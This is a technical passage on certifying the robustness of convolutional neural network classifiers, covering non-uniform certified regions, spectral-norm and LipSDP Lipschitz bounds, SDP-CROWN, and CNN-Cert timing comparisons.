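For the linear classifier, with ρ = 1 and δ = 0, we can work out each round exactly:

| Round | Reach along feature 1 | Reach along feature 2 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
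| 1 | 0.342 | 1.366 | −0.732 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 1.092 | −0.184 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 1.028 | −0.057 |
| 4 | 0.252 | 1.009 | −0.018 |
| After shrinking by 0.99 | 0.250 | 0.999 | +0.002 |

The rectangle approaches its best size from above, so after four rounds it still extends slightly past the decision boundary and certifies nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore finish by repeatedly multiplying every reach by 0.99 until all the constraints hold, which takes one step in this example. Each step preserves the rectangle's proportions, but on an MNIST image it divides the volume by about 2,600. If the network classifies x correctly with a margin above δ, this process must end, because the bounds approach the exact scores as the rectangle shrinks to a point.

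The proof depends only on this last check, so the earlier rounds can use bounds that are not strictly valid. Liu and colleagues suggest this for future work, with fast "soft" bounds for the search and strict ones for the last check. They also suggest using the shape of the boxes found for other images as a guide for a new image.

### Other architectures

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the method to any layer that computes fixed weighted sums. The derivation requires only that W is a fixed matrix. A convolution can be written as such a matrix, so the bounds, the gradient and the loop also apply to convolutional layers.

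The appendix also covers skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer. Residual networks (ResNets) and densely connected networks (DenseNets) contain many of them. Write W₂₃ for the weights from layer 2 to layer 3, and so on. If layer 2 feeds layer 4 both through layer 3 and directly, its unknown part m₂ affects layer 4 through the matrix

W₃₄D₃W₂₃ + W₂₄,

with one term for each path. When every layer feeds every later one, each additional layer doubles the number of paths from the input to the output. Liu and colleagues therefore build each matrix from the ones already computed, without listing the paths. (Their printed recursion starts its sum one layer too late and loses the direct connection, which is easy to correct.) They state that the number of matrix products is still quadratic in the number of layers. This is right for residual networks, where each layer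 has only a few incoming connections. If all pairs of layers are connected, their recursion needs a cubic number of products.

Max-pooling gets much less attention. Liu and colleagues write that it can count as a nonlinear function, with bounds from the same parallel lines. But their construction is for functions of one variable, and a max-pool has several. One exact solution is to write

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b),

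and to apply this repeatedly for larger windows. Max-pooling then consists of ReLUs and skip connections, which the appendix does cover, although every extra ReLU can loosen the bound.

The algebra is sound, but Liu and colleagues did not test the extension. The appendix therefore does not show how tight the bounds are on convolutional networks or how well the optimisation works on them.

### The cost of repeating the bound

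One bound takes O(N²n³) operations for N layers of at most n neurons, compared with O(Nn²) for interval propagation alone. In the MNIST network n is 3,380, so one product of two full-size matrices takes 3.9 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. If a fully connected layer for the ten digits follows the two convolutional layers, the recursion needs three products, or at most 1.2 × 10¹¹ multiplications. The true number is lower because most of the matrices are smaller than that:

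| Product | Multiplications with dense matrices | Multiplications without the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer × first layer | 7.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Output layer × the result | 23 million | 0.7 million |
| Output layer × second layer | 97 million | 1.3 million |

The first row has the largest saving. Skipping the zeros leaves only 45 × 9 = 405 multiplications for each neuron in the second layer. Over all three products, the zeros account for more than 99.9% of the multiplications in the dense computation.

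The program must repeat all of this at every gradient step, since a new ε changes the ranges and therefore the slopes. Back-propagation adds roughly twice as many multiplications as the bound itself requires. A search with 1,000 gradient steps would take about 2.3 × 10¹³ multiplications per image in dense form, around 200 times as many as a binary search with 15 steps. A graphics processor that performs 10¹³ multiplications a second would need a little over two seconds.

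The matrix form is practical for a network this small but soon becomes impractical for larger images, because doubling the width and height quadruples n and multiplies n³ by 64. A layer with 64 channels of 224 × 224 pixels has 3.2 million neurons, and at the same speed a single dense product would take 38 days. Liu and colleagues list the repeated bound computation as a problem for future work.

### The same steps without the matrix

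A framework with built-in convolution and automatic differentiation can perform every step without building the equivalent matrix. The interval bounds are the easiest. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, split the kernel K into its positive weights K⁺ and its negative weights K⁻, and compute

l_out = Conv(l, K⁺) + Conv(u, K⁻) + b and u_out = Conv(u, K⁺) + Conv(l, K⁻) + b.

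For a max-pooling layer, they apply the pooling once to the lower bounds and once to the upper bounds. They criticise earlier work for "approximating" convolutions with sparse fully connected layers. The sparse layer is exact, so "approximating" is misleading, but the objection to its inefficiency is fair.

For the linear bounds, each column of a matrix Mₛ contains one number per neuron of the current layer, so the program can treat the column as an image. To compute W D Mₛ, it multiplies each image by the ReLU slopes and then convolves it with the kernel. The first product in the table above takes 784 convolutions and about 100 million multiplications, 75 times fewer than with dense matrices. Storing only the window of pixels that each neuron can depend on accounts for the rest of the reduction. The vector φ needs one ordinary convolution per layer.

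Automatic differentiation then computes the gradient, as in training. The multipliers, slack variables and final shrinking involve only ε and the nine values v_j, so their code is the same for every architecture. Liu and colleagues designed their framework to accept any bounding method whose result is differentiable with respect to ε, and the convolutional forms of both methods meet this condition.

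### Oblique regions

The sides of all these boxes are parallel to the feature axes. As a further extension, Liu and colleagues propose oblique regions,

S = { x + A(ε ⊙ v) : ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1 },

where A is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the box (and may also reflect it). A rotated box can extend along combinations of features, such as two pixels that change together. In the linear example, the margin falls fastest in the direction (4, 1) and does not change at all in the direction (1, −4). A box with one side along each of these directions reaches 0.49 along the first and without limit along the second. The best upright rectangle has an area of only 1.

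Liu and colleagues did not implement the idea, which would take a lot of computation for images. An orthogonal 784 × 784 matrix has 306,936 free parameters, compared with 784 for the budget vector, and the optimisation would have to keep the matrix orthogonal at every step.

Rotation also removes an advantage of convolutional layers. For an upright box, the half-widths at the first layer are |W|ε, which the program can compute with one convolution by |K|. Rotating the box changes them to |WA|ε. A general rotation mixes distant pixels, so WA is usually dense, and the program must convolve every column of A separately before taking absolute values. At the first MNIST layer, this raises the number of multiplications from about 30,000 to 24 million. Rotating only within small patches of pixels would avoid most of these multiplications and still capture correlations between neighbours.

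### Later searches for a large box

Amoeba, a system by Li and colleagues, keeps the optimisation loop of Liu and colleagues but gives each feature separate left and right reaches. The objective becomes −Σ log(left reach + right reach). In their one-dimensional example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 changes its answer at 0.5. For the input 0.3, a symmetric region can extend only from 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can extend from 0 to 0.5.

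Amoeba uses only interval propagation. Li and colleagues tested it on fully connected networks and on LeNet, a small convolutional design, with 2,000 images from each of three datasets. On every network, the asymmetric boxes had a larger geometric mean width than both the uniform and the symmetric non-uniform boxes. On LeNet, the extra variables added at most 0.01 seconds per image to the search. Li and colleagues leave residual networks to future work because tightly bounding the outputs of larger networks is difficult.

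Dimitrov and colleagues avoid differentiating the bounds. Their certifier returns a linear function L(x) that lies below the margin everywhere in the current box. They then solve a linear program to find the smaller box with the largest total width on which L stays above a chosen threshold. The threshold starts slightly negative because L becomes more accurate as the box shrinks, and they raise it until the certifier can prove the box. The method works on both fully connected and convolutional networks with any certifier that supplies such a function, but its boxes contain only adversarial examples.

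Total width is convenient because it is linear, but maximising it can produce very thin boxes. In the linear example, the largest total reach comes from reaches of 0 and 2, which give a line segment with no area. Dimitrov and colleagues accept that a few pixels may each be fixed at a single value in exchange for wide ranges on the others.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, MaRVeL, replaces the loose bounds with a more accurate verifier. The verifier encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, with a variable for each ReLU that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. This encoding is exact but not differentiable, so MaRVeL takes the inputs with the smallest margin in the current box, computes the network's ordinary gradient at those inputs, and expands the box in directions that keep it away from them. If an expanded box contains adversarial examples, MaRVeL returns to the last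 certified box and stops expanding the sides that added those examples.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran MaRVeL on five convolutional networks, with a limit of one hour per image, and compared its boxes with the largest uniform regions that the same verifier could certify:

| Dataset and convolutional layers | Neurons | Width of uniform region | Mean width of MaRVeL's box | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
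| MNIST, 2 | 2,948 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 2,948 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 | 3,664 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1,188 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 4,368 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 32 |

This is direct evidence that unequal boxes can be wider than uniform ones around correctly classified images on convolutional networks. The ratio averages 3.1 but ranges from 1.2 to 5.9, and it is lower on the deeper network for both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To save time, MaRVeL treats at most 200 neurons per layer exactly and relaxes the rest, so it may be less accurate on larger layers. Its boxes are also asymmetric, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of asymmetry from that of unequal sides.

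The widths in the table are arithmetic means, so the volume cannot be calculated from them. The same limitation applies to the comparison with Liu and colleagues on fully connected networks, where MaRVeL's boxes were on average about five times as wide. MaRVeL maximises the total width, whereas Liu and colleagues maximise the product of the widths.

VeeP, an earlier system from *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022), handles the largest convolutional classifiers in this line of work. It gives each region one reach for each visual property, such as brightness or hue, instead of one for each pixel. Because a change in brightness moves all the pixels together, the region has only a few dimensions, and VeeP can divide it into pieces and certify them one after another, using the results so far to predict how large the next piece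 can be. The tests included AlexNet, an early large convolutional network, for ImageNet photographs and residual networks for CIFAR-10. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable reach.

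## Certificates built on norms and semidefinite programs

Bound propagation gives the same result whether a program works with a kernel or with its equivalent matrix. But certificates based on a Lipschitz constant reduce each layer to a single number, its operator norm. The kernel and the matrix have different norms, and only the norm of the matrix gives a valid certificate.

### From layer norms to a radius

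The operator norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For ordinary length (p = 2), it equals the largest singular value of W and also goes by the name of spectral norm. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so for a network with N layers the product

L = ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn such a bound into a radius. The shortest way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by half the gap each, which moves the list of scores by (margin)/√2. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

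(margin)/(√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1.5, the radius is 0.28. The rule of Eiras and colleagues, in which L bounds each score separately, gives 0.2.

A program computes L once per network and then needs only one forward pass per image to find its margin. The bound is loose, because the product is exact only if every layer stretches its input as much as it can and the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most.

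### The norm of a convolution

The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) adds neighbouring inputs. As a vector, it has Euclidean norm √2 ≈ 1.41, but a layer using it can nearly double the norm of a long input. This happens when all the inputs are equal, because every output is then twice as large as an input. Without padding, the layer's exact norm for n inputs is 2·cos(π/(2n)), which is 1.41 for two inputs, 1.73 for three and 1.98 for ten, and approaches 2 as n grows.

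A certifier that used the kernel length, √2, would be unsound. In a chain of ten such layers with a ReLU after each, the ReLUs have no effect as long as all values are positive, so a constant change to a long input grows by a factor of about 1,024. The product of the kernel lengths is 32, so the claimed radius would be about 32 times too large.

With several channels, the analogous shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a matrix T with one row per output channel and one column per weight in that channel's window. Its norm is a popular estimate for regularising networks during training, but Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, warn that it often differs greatly from the layer's true norm. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, found the factor that makes it safe. For a kernel of height h and width w,

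‖M‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖T‖,

where M is the equivalent matrix. The reason is simple. The layer multiplies each patch of the image by T, so the squared length of the output is at most ‖T‖² times the total squared length of all patches. Each pixel appears in at most hw patches, so that total is at most hw times the squared length of the image. For the kernel (1, 1), the corrected value is √2 · √2 = 2, exactly the limit for long inputs.

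Singla and Feizi prove the bound for a stride of 1 and circular padding, where the kernel wraps around to the opposite edge of the image. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) extends it to ordinary convolutions, and the patch argument holds for any padding. A stride of t reduces the factor to √(⌈h/t⌉·⌈w/t⌉) because each pixel then appears in fewer patches.

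Three other ways of reshaping the kernel give valid bounds with the same factor, and Singla and Feizi take the smallest of the four. They tested this bound on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For the 3 × 3 layers, it was between 1.02 and 1.55 times the exact norm and took about 0.03 seconds per layer to compute. For the first layer, which has a 7 × 7 kernel, the bound was 28.9 and the exact norm was 15.9.

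### Exact norms and the effect of padding

Sedghi and colleagues compute the exact norm of a convolution with circular padding. Such a convolution maps a wave to a wave of the same frequency, so it acts on each frequency separately. With one channel, its singular values are the magnitudes of the kernel's Fourier transform, and its norm is the largest of them. For example, the kernel (1, 1) multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by 2·|cos(ω/2)|. This factor is largest for a constant input (ω = 0), so the norm is 2.

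With m input and m output channels, each frequency has its own m × m matrix. The layer's norm is the largest of these matrices' norms, and two lines of Python can compute it. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, this means handling 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows and columns, which reduces the work by a factor of roughly a million.

Most networks pad with zeros instead, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier argument then fails. The circular norm can be smaller than the true norm. For example, with wrapping, the kernel (1, −1) on three inputs gives the outputs a₀ − a₁, a₁ − a₂ and a₂ − a₀, and the norm is 1.73. With a zero after the last input, the third output is a₂ and the norm is 1.80. Adding as many zeros as the kernel width minus one before wrapping fixes this, because the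 kernel then never combines values from opposite ends of the input. In the example, one added zero makes four inputs, and their Fourier norm is 2, a valid upper bound.

Power iteration avoids the Fourier transform. It repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a trial image and measures how much the image grows. Any trial image gives a value no larger than the true norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below, and stopping before it converges gives an unsound certificate. In the tests in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024), the estimate could still be well below the true norm after 100 iterations.

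Delattre and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the norm from above. Each round replaces the matrix W by WᵀW, which squares its norm. Taking roots of any upper bound on the result then undoes the squaring and shrinks the overestimate. For a zero-padded convolution, this only requires convolving the kernel with its mirror image and summing the absolute weights. The absolute weights of the kernel (1, 1, −1) sum to 3, and its corrected kernel length is also 3. One round gives (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1), whose absolute weights sum to 5. This lowers the bound to √5 ≈ 2.24, the exact limit of the norm for long inputs.

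They also give a factor that converts their bound for circular padding into one for zero padding. For a 3 × 3 kernel, a 224 × 224 image and t = 5, their printed formula gives a factor of 1.005. The sampling theorem they rely on requires a correction term twice as large, which raises the factor to 1.011.

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives the newest of these bounds. It keeps the kernel as a four-dimensional array and multiplies its tensor norm, the four-dimensional counterpart of the largest singular value, by √(hw). The bound is never looser than that of Singla and Feizi and covers zero padding, circular padding and strides. On random kernels it exceeded the exact norm by 1 to 13%, while the older bound was 1.6 to 2.6 times the exact norm.

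| Method | Padding | Cost grows with image size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform (Sedghi and colleagues) | Circular | Yes | Exact |
| Power iteration | Zero | Yes | At or below the true norm |
| Reshaped kernels (Singla and Feizi) | Any | No | 1.1 to 3.5 times the true norm |
| Tensor norm (Grishina and colleagues) | Any | No | 1.01 to 1.8 times the true norm |
| Gram iteration on the kernel (Delattre and colleagues) | Zero | No | Upper bound that tightens with each round |

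The ratios are from Grishina and colleagues' measurements on the 17 layers of ResNet-18 with kernels larger than 1 × 1. A certificate multiplies the layers' bounds together, so small differences matter. In a plain chain of these 17 layers, the overestimates would multiply to a factor of about 15 with the tensor norm and about 940 with the reshaped kernels.

However, the tensor norm has a weakness for certification because the program computes it with a higher-order power method, which can stop at a local optimum and return a value that is too small. Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts, which make this less likely but don't rule it out. The reshaped kernels are ordinary matrices of moderate size, so a standard routine can compute their norms reliably.

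### LipSDP

Even with exact layer norms, their product can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂/2), and the outputs are h₁/2 and 2h₂. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, takes account of how successive layers fit together. Consider any two inputs that differ by Δx. Write Δz and Δa for the differences this causes before and after the ReLUs, and Δy for the difference in the outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so

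Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i.

LipSDP looks for weights λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest ρ for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢΔaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

holds for every Δx and Δa. The right-hand side is never negative in the real network, so √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. The condition amounts to saying that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and optimising under such a condition is called semidefinite programming. In the example, LipSDP finds the true value of 1 if each neuron has its own weight. If the neurons in a layer must share one weight, which is faster, it finds 2.13.

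A third variant, which also couples pairs of neurons, is unsound because it assumes that the inequality above holds for the difference between two neurons. This fails when the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The outputs rise by 1 and 0, so the left-hand side is (1 − 0)·((1 − 1) − (1 − 0)) = −1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by allowing only separate weights for each neuron.

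Fazlyab and colleagues proved their theorems for fully connected networks and tested the method only on those. With one weight per neuron, the method took 5 seconds on a single-hidden-layer network with 500 neurons and 12 minutes on one with 3,000. They handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser.

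They suggest unrolling a convolutional network into a fully connected one by using the equivalent matrix. This is valid, but the semidefinite condition has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the zeros in the equivalent matrix don't reduce that number. Even the small MNIST network described earlier needs 784 + 3,380 + 2,880 = 7,044 rows.

Several later methods split the condition into smaller parts. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace it with an equivalent set of smaller conditions without losing accuracy. ECLipsE processes the layers one at a time, and its memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). This helps with deep networks, but unrolled convolutions are difficult because they are wide. *Improved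 Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rates methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of layer norms.

### Convolutions as two-dimensional systems

Another way to shrink the program is to keep the convolution as a convolution. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, borrow a description from control theory, in which a system reads a signal step by step and remembers what it still needs in a state. For the kernel (1, 1), the state s holds the previous input:

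s[i + 1] = u[i] and y[i] = s[i] + u[i].

For images, a Roesser model has one state that moves down the rows and another that moves along the columns. The size of its matrices depends on the kernel and the number of channels but not on the image size. All neurons in a channel share one weight λ, since the same inequality must hold at every position.

This saving can make the bound looser. The bound on the convolutional part holds for images of any size, so for the kernel (1, 1) it cannot be smaller than 2, even if the input has only three entries. Once the network flattens its last feature maps for a fully connected layer, that layer again has a column for every neuron.

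Pauli and colleagues' method handles convolutions with any stride, average and max pooling, residual connections, and fully connected layers. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report bounds much smaller than the product of spectral norms and better scaling than earlier semidefinite methods.

*LipKernel* (2024) uses the same description during training. It constructs each kernel so that the finished network meets a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance, and supports dilated convolutions and zero padding. After training, the layers are ordinary convolutions and run orders of magnitude faster than layers that enforce the bound through Fourier transforms. But LipKernel can't certify a network that someone else has already trained.

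### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines layer norms with linear bound propagation. Linear bounds on a ReLU layer let each neuron reach the end of its range independently of the others, which suits a box but not a ball. The smallest cube around a ball of radius r in n dimensions has corners at distance √n · r from its center, so the bounds allow for perturbations that the ball excludes.

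On the disc of radius 1 around zero, bound propagation gives −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but uses a semidefinite argument to raise the constant from −1 to −0.71. This raises the bound's minimum on the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the function's exact minimum there. For a single ReLU layer centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant improves by a factor of up to √n. For deeper networks, they have no such formula and measure the gain instead.

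SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer, but it needs a ball that contains all possible values at each layer. The ball's radius is the input radius times the norms of the layers so far. An underestimated convolution norm would therefore make SDP-CROWN unsound too, although the rest of its calculation is ordinary bound propagation.

Chiu and colleagues tested one fully connected network and eight convolutional networks without pooling. The largest had 65,546 neurons, including the input pixels. The table shows the share of 200 test images that each method certified on six of these networks. The second-to-last column shows the share on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit for any sound certifier.

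| Network | Neurons | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Survived attack | Seconds per image, SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.5% | 32.5% | 54% | 2.5 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 12 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0% | 79.5% | 84% | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 22.5% | 46% | 50.5% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 0% | 49.5% | 59.5% | 16 |
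| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 2.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% | 73 |

SDP-CROWN was the best method on all eight convolutional networks. But on the fully connected network, a slower semidefinite method certified 53% of the images, taking about 0.3 hours per image. That method was too slow for the other networks. These results are weak evidence about how the two kinds of layer compare, because the fully connected network was also by far the smallest and was tested at a radius of 1.0, while the MNIST convolutional networks were tested at 0.3.

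In the same experiments, Chiu and colleagues ran LipSDP on a CIFAR-10 network with 5,650 neurons, with its convolutions unrolled. Without splitting, it took an hour and certified only two percentage points more images than the product of layer norms. The researchers had retrained all the networks to keep that product small, which left LipSDP little to improve, so these results may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

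### Weighted norms and non-uniform regions

All these certificates describe a ball, and a change of units turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Let E be the diagonal matrix with the budget vector ε on its diagonal, so that the region is x + Ev for all v of length at most 1. As a function of v, the network has first-layer weights W₁E, and every other layer is unchanged. The region is safe if

√2 · ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁E‖ < margin.

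Only the norm of the first layer needs recomputing. For the earlier linear classifier, working with the margin directly removes the factor √2. The condition becomes √(16ε₁² + ε₂²) < 2, which gives the same best ellipse as before.

If the first layer is a convolution with equivalent matrix M, then ME is not a convolution, because each pixel has its own budget, so the Fourier method no longer applies. Multiplying ‖M‖ by the largest budget is safe but pointless, since it certifies the whole ball enclosing the ellipsoid. For the kernel (1, 1) and ε = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), this gives 0.52, while the norm of ME is 0.45. A program can instead apply Gram iteration to ME, provided it tracks positions.

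The extra work gains almost nothing, however. With circular padding and a stride of 1, shifting the budgets across the image leaves ‖ME‖ unchanged, because the layer treats all positions alike. Since ‖ME‖ is a convex function of ε, replacing the budgets by their average over all shifts cannot increase it, and this averaging cannot reduce the volume. The largest ellipsoid that a product of layer norms can certify therefore has the same budget at every pixel of a channel, and for a greyscale image it is a ball. Zero padding changes this only through the edges of the image. A fully connected first layer has no such symmetry, so a non-uniform region can be much larger than a ball. Even then, its proportions are the same for every image, because the image affects the condition only through the margin.

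Certificates that use more than the first layer's norm can avoid this limit. Fazlyab and colleagues note that LipSDP also works with weighted norms. One replaces ρ‖Δx‖² with Σ dᵢΔxᵢ², where a small dᵢ lets the certified region extend further along feature i, and solves the whole semidefinite program again. One can also treat the dᵢ as unknowns and minimise their sum, although this does not exactly maximise the region's volume. In the two-dimensional systems of Pauli and colleagues, the same matrices apply at every position, so it is easy to set a separate budget for each channel but not for each pixel.

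SDP-CROWN depends on the image itself, so its best region can differ from one image to the next. In an appendix, Chiu and colleagues extend it to ellipsoids with a separate reach for every neuron. To pass from one layer to the next, the program computes the length yᵢ of each row of WE, and then multiplies all these lengths by the norm of WE with its rows scaled to length 1. For the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) and an input disc of radius 1, this gives reaches of 0.85 and 1.90, while the enclosing ball has radius 1.62. (The paper prints 0.546 and 1.936, which cannot be right, because the first output alone can reach 0.707.)

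For a convolution, the row lengths come from convolving the squared kernel with the squared budgets, as in the first-layer formula for ellipsoids. The scaled norm is harder to compute because every layer has a different position-dependent matrix, whose norm needs a guaranteed upper bound. It takes less computation to use the ellipsoid only at the input, compute ‖W₁E‖ once, and continue with balls. The ranges of the neurons and the lines around each ReLU also have to be recomputed for the new region. Chiu and colleagues report no experiments with non-uniform input regions.

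Boxes such as those of Liu and colleagues are also hard to cover with an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid whose semi-axes equal the half-widths of an n-dimensional box leaves out the box's corners, and must be enlarged by a factor of √n to contain them. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that factor is 28, so these methods suit regions that are already ellipsoids.

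## Timed comparisons on the same convolutional networks

Linear bound propagation proves the same region from kernels as from equivalent matrices, so the two forms differ only in the time and memory they need. Boopathy and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2018, timing CNN-Cert, their certifier that works on the kernels, against older certifiers that received the same networks in fully connected form. All the programs ran on a CPU, and graphics processors have since made the absolute times obsolete. The ratios are still informative because few later experiments run both forms on the same network.

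### How CNN-Cert carries the bounds

Write α_L and α_U for the slopes of the lower and upper lines around each ReLU. CNN-Cert picks a line according to the sign of the kernel's weight, so in the upper bound on the output at position x, the coefficient at kernel entry i is

A[x, i] = K⁺[i]·α_U[x + i] + K⁻[i]·α_L[x + i],

where K⁺ contains only the positive weights of the kernel and K⁻ only the negative ones. For a lower bound, α_U and α_L change places.

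Suppose the kernel (1, −1) is applied to two ReLU neurons whose inputs z₀ and z₁ lie in [−1, 3] and [−3, 1]. The upper lines have slopes 0.75 and 0.25, and the adaptive lower lines have slopes 1 and 0. The output then lies between z₀ − 0.25z₁ − 0.75 and 0.75z₀ + 0.75. Because these bounds have different coefficients, (1, −0.25) and (0.75, 0), CNN-Cert has to carry two windows back through the network for every neuron. The windows would be identical if each neuron's upper and lower lines were parallel.

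A residual block adds its input to the output of two convolutions with a ReLU between them. CNN-Cert bounds the convolutional branch as above, then adds 1 to the coefficient for the neuron's own position and channel to account for the direct connection. If the branch's coefficient there is −0.4, the total is 0.6. Bounding the branches separately and adding their ranges would make that input's contribution as wide as a coefficient of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 would.

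Batch normalisation rescales each channel to make training more stable. After training, it multiplies the channel by one fixed number and adds another, so it is affine and CNN-Cert handles it exactly. Of these blocks, only the activations and max-pooling loosen the bound.

### Predicted speed-ups

Suppose an image has r × r pixels and a network has m layers, each with n filters of k × k weights. A layer then has about r²n neurons. The certifier needs on the order of m² matrix products, each cubic in the layer width, so Boopathy and colleagues put the cost of the fully connected form at O(r⁶m²n³). For CNN-Cert they give O(r²m⁶k⁴n³). The predicted speed-up is the ratio

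r⁶m²n³ / (r²m⁶k⁴n³) = (r/(mk))⁴.

The product mk is a rough upper limit on the width of a receptive field after m layers. When the receptive field fills the image, the ratio is 1 and the kernels save nothing. With 3 × 3 kernels this happens after about 9 layers for MNIST digits and about 75 layers for photographs 224 pixels wide.

For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the formula predicts a speed-up of (32/21)⁴ ≈ 5.4, and the measured speed-ups were 4.5 to 5.2. This agreement is partly luck, because the formula ignores constant factors. For a two-layer network on MNIST, it predicts a speed-up of 474, but the measured speed-ups were 12 to 14.

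The published count for CNN-Cert is also higher than necessary. Each of the r²n neurons in a layer has a window of at most (mk)²n coefficients, and one step back multiplies each coefficient by k²n kernel weights. That gives r²m²k⁴n³ multiplications per step and r²m⁴k⁴n³ in total, a factor of m² below the published count. The measured times fit the lower count better. On MNIST networks with five filters per layer, CNN-Cert took 15 to 16 times as long with eight layers as with four (for p = 1 and p = 2). Doubling the depth should multiply the time by 16 under the lower count and by 64 under the published one.

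A program that uses equivalent matrices can also skip the zeros in them. If it stores the weights sparsely but the coefficients densely, one product takes r²n · r²n · k²n = r⁴k²n³ multiplications. Dividing this count by the lower count for CNN-Cert gives a predicted speed-up of only (r/(mk))².

Boopathy and colleagues tested two versions of Fast-Lin, the certifier of Weng and colleagues. The original uses dense matrices, and Boopathy and colleagues wrote the other to use sparse ones. The table compares the predictions with their measurements for networks with five filters per layer. The layer counts include the final fully connected layer, and each range covers p = ∞, 2 and 1, where p = 1 limits the sum of the absolute changes.

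| Network | (r/(mk))⁴ | Measured, dense Fast-Lin | (r/(mk))² | Measured, sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 474 | 11.7–14.2 | 21.8 | 20.9–25.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 94 | 15.8–17.2 | 9.7 | 9.2–9.6 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 30 | 3.9–10.5 | 5.4 | 1.9–5.2 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 12 | 3.4–8.2 | 3.5 | 1.4–3.0 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 5.9 | 5.5–5.6 | 2.4 | 2.1–2.3 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 3.2 | 3.9–4.3 | 1.8 | 1.5–1.6 |
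| MNIST, 8 layers | 1.9 | 3.4–8.8 | 1.4 | 1.2–1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 5.4 | 4.5–5.2 | 2.3 | 1.4–1.5 |

The squared formula predicts the speed-up over sparse matrices quite well, even without a constant factor. The fourth-power formula greatly overestimates the speed-up over dense matrices on shallow networks, probably because dense multiplication uses highly tuned library routines, which perform far more operations per second than sparse or hand-written code. On the two-layer network, the sparse version of Fast-Lin was slower than the dense one.

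### Measured times

Each measurement is an average over ten random test images, and each time is how long the certifier took to find the largest uniform radius it could prove. In the main table of Boopathy and colleagues, which covers five networks with 8,680 to 34,720 hidden neurons, CNN-Cert was 3.4 to 10.5 times as fast as dense Fast-Lin but only 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast as the sparse version. The 17-fold speed-up in their abstract is also relative to dense Fast-Lin and comes from the three-layer network in the appendix.

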